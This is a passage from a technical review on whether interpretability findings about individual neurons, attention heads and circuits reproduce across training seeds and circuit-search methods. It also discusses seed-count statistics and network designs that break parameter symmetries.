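Even if a rotation perfectly aligned two models' residual streams, their heads and neurons could still play different roles. Rotating the residual stream changes neither a neuron's activity nor a head's attention pattern, so if the models differed only by a rotation and a relabelling, every neuron would have a perfect counterpart in the other model. Gurnee and colleagues found close counterparts for only about 1% of neurons in Pythia-160M, so the runs must also differ in how they divide the computation among neurons.

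Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable across seeds than the heads were. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because they measured the stream with a score that ignores rotations and compares a whole layer at once. But a more stable stream fits the other evidence, since different heads can contribute to a similar total.

### Convergence or divergence?

The strongest evidence that separately trained models converge concerns what they represent and when they learn it. van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of their 50 Pythia runs to predict seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The activations carried similar amounts of information about these properties across seeds, and the amounts rose at similar training steps. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar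 large-scale structure in the attention heads of four small models, with most differences appearing later in training. Neither result shows that different models use the same number of heads or neurons for a given role.

Separately trained models differ more clearly in their individual units and predictions. The Pythia runs ended with an agreement score of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, which means that two runs give the same answer about 62.5% of the time if chance agreement is 25%. The score had peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answers at that point.

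Fehlauer and colleagues found that separately trained models' final predictions agreed more for common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words, nouns and verbs. For rare words, the predictions agreed less after training than before. Untrained models all assign nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions start out similar.

The task may explain much of this pattern. Attending to the previous token or recognizing a common word helps with almost every text, so training pushes every run towards units that do these things. A rare word provides a weaker signal, and many ways of dividing the remaining work among units may give nearly the same loss. This fits the theory that units learn strong features first, but nobody has measured how strong each feature is in a language model and tested whether that predicts which specialists recur.

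It is also unclear whether larger models are more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models' predictions became more similar again late in training, and that this happened faster in larger models. Bali and colleagues, however, found that middle-layer heads were less stable in deeper models. GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, but so did Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small. Size alone therefore can't explain the difference. Larger models could converge in their predictions while dividing the work among their units in more varied ways, because extra units allow more ways to compute nearly the same function. The models in these comparisons have at most about 410 million parameters, so the results don't show what happens in the much larger models now in use.

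## How can findings about individual units be made reproducible?

Suppose researchers report that head 5 in layer 3 of a language model copies names. Anyone with the same weights can check this. In a model trained from another seed, head 5 may do something else. Whether that contradicts the finding depends on how general the researchers' claim was.

### Four versions of one claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
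|---|---|
| In this model, head 5 in layer 3 copies names. | Disabling the head makes this model worse at repeating names, on prompts the researchers did not use to find it. |
| Every run of this training recipe produces a head that copies names. | The same test on all heads in many runs, with a baseline for chance matches. |
| The head that copies names forms after about 2 billion tokens. | The same test at closely spaced checkpoints of several runs. |
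| 80% of runs produce a head that copies names. | A pass mark chosen in advance, and enough runs to estimate a percentage. |

Only a claim about a single model can identify a head by its number, such as head 5. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a claim about every run has to identify the head by its function. Naming the layer is also risky, because previous-token heads sometimes form in a different layer when the seed changes. A claim about how often the head forms across runs is the most general of the three, because it also covers runs where the head never forms. A claim about every run is the special case where the frequency is 100%, which no finite number of runs can prove.

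A more abstract description can hold across runs when a detailed one does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2023 study of networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition. The networks consistently used the same algorithm, but the representations they learned varied with the seed.

Searching every head for a function also makes false matches likely. Suppose an unrelated head has a 1% chance of passing a test for copying names. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one of 144 heads in a model passes by luck is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76%. Most runs would then appear to contain a name-copying head even if none did. Running the same search on models with random weights would expose part of this problem.

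### How many seeds are enough?

If a mechanism forms in a share q of runs, the chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 20%, this chance is 5.5% after 13 runs and 4.4% after 14, so researchers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once.

| Share of runs with the mechanism | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
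| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Finding a mechanism in three out of three training runs is weak evidence that it forms reliably. A mechanism that forms in half of all runs will appear in all three one time in eight, and one that forms in 37% of runs will do so about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, three agreeing runs therefore rule out only rates below 37%. If researchers noticed the mechanism in one run and then looked for it in the other two, only those two test whether it recurs, and they rule out only rates below 22%.

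Ten runs are available for each of the five Pythia model sizes with extra seeds. If a mechanism forms in all ten, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it forms in at least 74% of runs. Showing at the same confidence level that it forms in more than 90% takes 29 runs without a failure. Intermediate frequencies are even harder to estimate. If the mechanism forms in 10 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 11% to 33%.

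These figures reflect only the variation that the researchers allowed. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 50 times does not show how often pretraining would produce the same head. The largest models are usually trained only once, so researchers can directly test only claims about the model that run produced.

### Does interpretability have to study training?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI must explain how training produces a model's behaviour, not just describe the finished model. They point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. They call "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" the wrong level of description because the neurons involved in a mechanism can change between checkpoints and model sizes.

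One case study is of neurons that respond to only one class of image. These once looked like a promising way to understand a network, but later work found that they harmed performance, and another study found that they were a remnant of early training. Induction heads are the more successful case, because researchers have tracked their connection to in-context learning through training and across settings. Researchers also changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure, and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability.

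The paper also covers memorization. Researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text seen late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but better methods later confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues judge progress by whether researchers can predict the outcome of training, intervene during it, and design a procedure that reliably gives the result they want. By this standard, they consider fairness research further behind, since it mostly measures bias after training.

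Someone responsible for a deployed model can argue that a finding about it need not hold for other seeds, because all its users interact with the same weights. If head 5 in layer 3 causes the model to reveal names, engineers need to know whether disabling that head stops the leak. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining what a finished model did "certainly has some utility", for instance for product assurance and compliance, but consider it scientifically limited.

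Much of this disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. Biderman and colleagues give a parallel from data attribution, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others hold the actual run fixed. The two kinds of method measure different things, and researchers cause confusion when they treat them as the same.

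The reply is right about the deployed model, as long as the claim specifies the checkpoint, since heads can change roles during training. It does not extend to the next model, even one trained with the same recipe. Tests on the finished weights alone also cannot explain why a head exists. They can show that a head contributes nothing, but not that it is left over from an earlier stage of training.

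### Unstable methods and unstable networks

Even a claim about one model can fail to replicate if the method that produced it is unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in models whose weights never changed, so none of the variation came from retraining. They studied methods for finding a circuit, the set of connections inside a model that matter for a task. These methods work roughly as follows:

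1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on an altered version, such as one with a different name.
2. For each connection, estimate how much the output for the normal prompt would change if the connection carried its signal from the altered prompt.
3. Average these scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections.

The scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated them exactly for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an error of about 10%, which can easily reverse the order of two connections whose true scores differ by 5%. Because the cut-off determines which connections are included, such a reversal can produce a different circuit.

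To measure how much a circuit depends on the sample of examples used to find it, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling its examples with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.80, but they tested this on only two of the tasks.

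The settings of the method mattered even more. In one billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same task. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which implies that they shared only three connections, yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8. The index counts all connections equally, so it could be low even when circuits share a stable core and differ mainly in their weaker connections.

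Some of the variation may come from the model rather than the method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a search method that substantially reduced the variation between samples of prompts. But results also varied between rewordings, because prompts with different templates tended to activate different circuits. A better method cannot remove this variation, and the circuit for one template may not explain the whole task.

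Unstable circuits can still contain information. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the circuit search on one model and one task, using only choices from published implementations. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The random seed in that study selects the prompts, not the model's initial weights, so "stable across seeds" in this literature can mean stable across prompt selections or across initial weights.

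*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose decisions about which components belong to a circuit are guaranteed to hold under small changes to the dataset. The method can use any circuit search. It runs the search many times, randomly deleting some of the examples each time, and counts how often the search selects each component. If nearly all the runs agree on a component, the method certifies it as in or out of the circuit. Otherwise it abstains.

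Suppose each run deletes each example independently with probability 0.9, and more than 95% of runs select a certain connection. If someone changes five examples, a run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the changes have no effect on it. The changes can affect at most the other 41% of runs, so at least 54% still select the connection. Changing any five examples is therefore guaranteed not to overturn the majority, though changing six might.

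In tests on image models and GPT-2 small, certified circuits were smaller and often more accurate than uncertified ones. The certified circuits for language tasks used up to 80% fewer connections with the same or better accuracy. The guarantee does not cover retraining, and voting cannot correct a search that makes the same mistake every time.

To separate the two kinds of instability, researchers can repeat the search several times on each of several trained models. Suppose the average Jaccard index is 0.56 between searches on the same model and 0.50 between searches on different models whose heads have been matched. Most of the disagreement then comes from the method. If the second figure were 0.10, most would come from differences between the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends varying both training seeds and method settings, but warns that a full evaluation may require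 too many resources for large studies.

### Removing the symmetry from the network

Another approach is to build networks whose units are not interchangeable, so that a given unit has the same role in every run. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, proposed two designs:

- **W-asymmetric networks** give each unit its own random set of incoming connections whose weights never change. Exchanging two units would also require exchanging these fixed weights, which training cannot do.
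- **σ-asymmetric networks** replace the usual activation function with one that multiplies each unit's input by a factor between 0 and 1. A fixed random mixture of all the units' inputs determines this factor.

To see whether units corresponded across runs, Lim and colleagues tested for linear mode connectivity, which holds when the straight line between two trained sets of weights stays at low loss. They measured the barrier at the midpoint:

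barrier = loss of the averaged weights − average loss of the two networks.

Relabelling alone can create a barrier. In the earlier toy example, the solutions (1, 2) and (2, 1) differ only in how their units are labelled, but averaging them raises the loss from 0 to 0.031. The usual remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. The table compares this remedy with the two asymmetric designs, which Lim and colleagues averaged without reordering.

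| Network | Standard | Standard, units reordered | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet image classifier | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network for research papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The W-asymmetric design almost removed the barrier in the wide classifier. This suggests that each unit had a compatible role in both runs, since averaging a date detector with a name detector would normally damage both. But Lim and colleagues did not compare the units' functions directly or explore interpretability extensively. Trained weights from different runs were often about as far apart as in standard networks, so a low barrier does not mean two runs reached the same weights.

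Asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially with settings that make them less like standard ones. The fixed weights also need to be large. Lim and colleagues typically gave them a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights.

The networks in each pair shared fixed weights that researchers had drawn at random once. This makes some of the randomness that would normally vary with the seed part of the architecture. Unit 7 may detect dates in every run with one set of fixed weights but do something else with another, so a claim about the task in general would still require several sets.

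In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) combine the fixed random shift of the weights described earlier with weight decay in a method called syre, which aims to keep networks out of symmetric states. They prove that even a tiny shift is enough, though the strength of the effect depends on the size of the shift and the weight decay. Keeping networks out of symmetric states requires much less than giving each unit the same role in every run.

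### When do units correspond across runs?

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* explains why removing the exact symmetry may not be enough to make neurons identifiable, meaning that the same features go to the same neurons in independent runs. For example, if a neuron has no connection to one pixel of an image but neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, it can use those instead and still take on the same role as a fully connected neuron.

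The key factor is how difficult it is for two neurons to exchange roles. The theory measures this difficulty by the size of the trainable weights each neuron needs, because weight decay and gradient descent both tend to keep weights small. Suppose two neurons have one incoming weight each, made up of a fixed part and a trainable part, and the task requires total weights of 1.2 and −0.7.

| Fixed parts | Sum of squared trainable weights | After exchanging roles |
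|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 7.73 |
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 1.89 | 1.97 |

Large fixed parts give one assignment a much lower loss than the other, so different runs should settle on the same one. Small fixed parts still break the symmetry, but the two assignments then have almost the same loss, and the initial weights can determine which one a run settles on.

Experiments supported this. W-asymmetric networks whose fixed weights were all zero had high barriers without reordering, much like standard networks. As the fixed weights grew, pairing each neuron with the neuron in the same position in the other run became almost as good as the best pairing the researchers could find. Reordering still lowered the barrier for image classifiers trained with syre, so their neurons did not fully correspond.

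The data also matter, because when the inputs vary in only a few directions, many neurons have fixed weights that look almost the same on those inputs. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, averaging two runs reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two directions, by 15.7 points with eight, and by 6.1 points with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

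Removing connections, without also fixing weights, can be enough for some kinds of data. In another experiment, two signals determined the target. Networks with only connections removed could be averaged successfully when each signal appeared in a single input, but not when each signal was copied to ten inputs, because a neuron disconnected from one copy could still receive the signal from another.

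Large fixed weights make neurons identifiable, but they limit feature learning by keeping each neuron close to a random function. A two-layer ReLU network provably cannot approximate some targets well if its trainable weights remain relatively small.

The theory assumes that different runs learn essentially the same features, and it mainly explains which neuron learns which. If one run learns a feature that another misses, fixed weights cannot by themselves add it. They can affect which features a run learns by making some easier to learn than others, which could make runs agree more but also make them less representative of ordinary networks.

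### Assigning roles through the initial weights

Initialization can assign slots to units without changing the architecture. In *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry*, Al Ammiri gives each first-layer unit a predetermined weight vector. The middle layers start close to the identity, so each unit initially passes on the signal from the unit in the same position in the layer below. Only small parts of the initial weights are random, so a unit's position keeps roughly the same meaning through the network.

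Al Ammiri tested this on four regression tasks and a small image classifier. With this approach, networks trained from different seeds ended up about a tenth as far apart as pairs with ordinary initial weights. A matching algorithm paired every unit with the one in the same position in the other network. Initial vectors based on knowledge of the task also improved accuracy on physics problems, but someone must have that knowledge to choose them.

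This method keeps unit labels consistent across runs by starting the runs from nearly the same weights. The shared start may also lead the runs to learn the same roles, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the task requires those roles. The architecture is still permutation-symmetric, so it doesn't prevent units from changing roles later.

### A preferred direction inside each attention head

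Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, address a different symmetry. An attention head scores tokens by the inner product of query and key vectors, so rotating all the queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. They add a random, untrained vector to the queries and another to the values, and draw new ones for every batch. The vectors added to the queries have a nonzero average, which gives each head a preferred direction.

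A head can then amplify a token by aligning its key with this direction, so researchers can list the tokens that each head favours. One first-layer head favoured words that often begin sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given", and suppressed word fragments such as "oll". But all heads draw their added vectors from the same distributions, so they remain interchangeable. The method makes a head easier to interpret but does not determine which head takes on a given role.

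The effect on performance depended on the optimizer and the seed. Silverstein and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. With an optimizer that uses less memory than the standard one, the average loss over four seeds fell from 3.88 to 3.39. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, the best loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. The gain with the memory-saving optimizer shrank to 0.03 when the models used a more common activation function.

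On a set of logic puzzles, two of the four seeds improved by about 4 percentage points and one stayed the same. Seed 123 got worse by 8.3 points, although its loss had improved by 0.57. All four scores are multiples of 1/24, so the drop is probably only two answers.

Silverstein and colleagues noticed that seed 123 gave punctuation much less emphasis than the seeds that improved. Across 11 models with the more common activation function, greater emphasis on punctuation correlated with larger gains on the puzzles (r = 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.92). The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new seeds.
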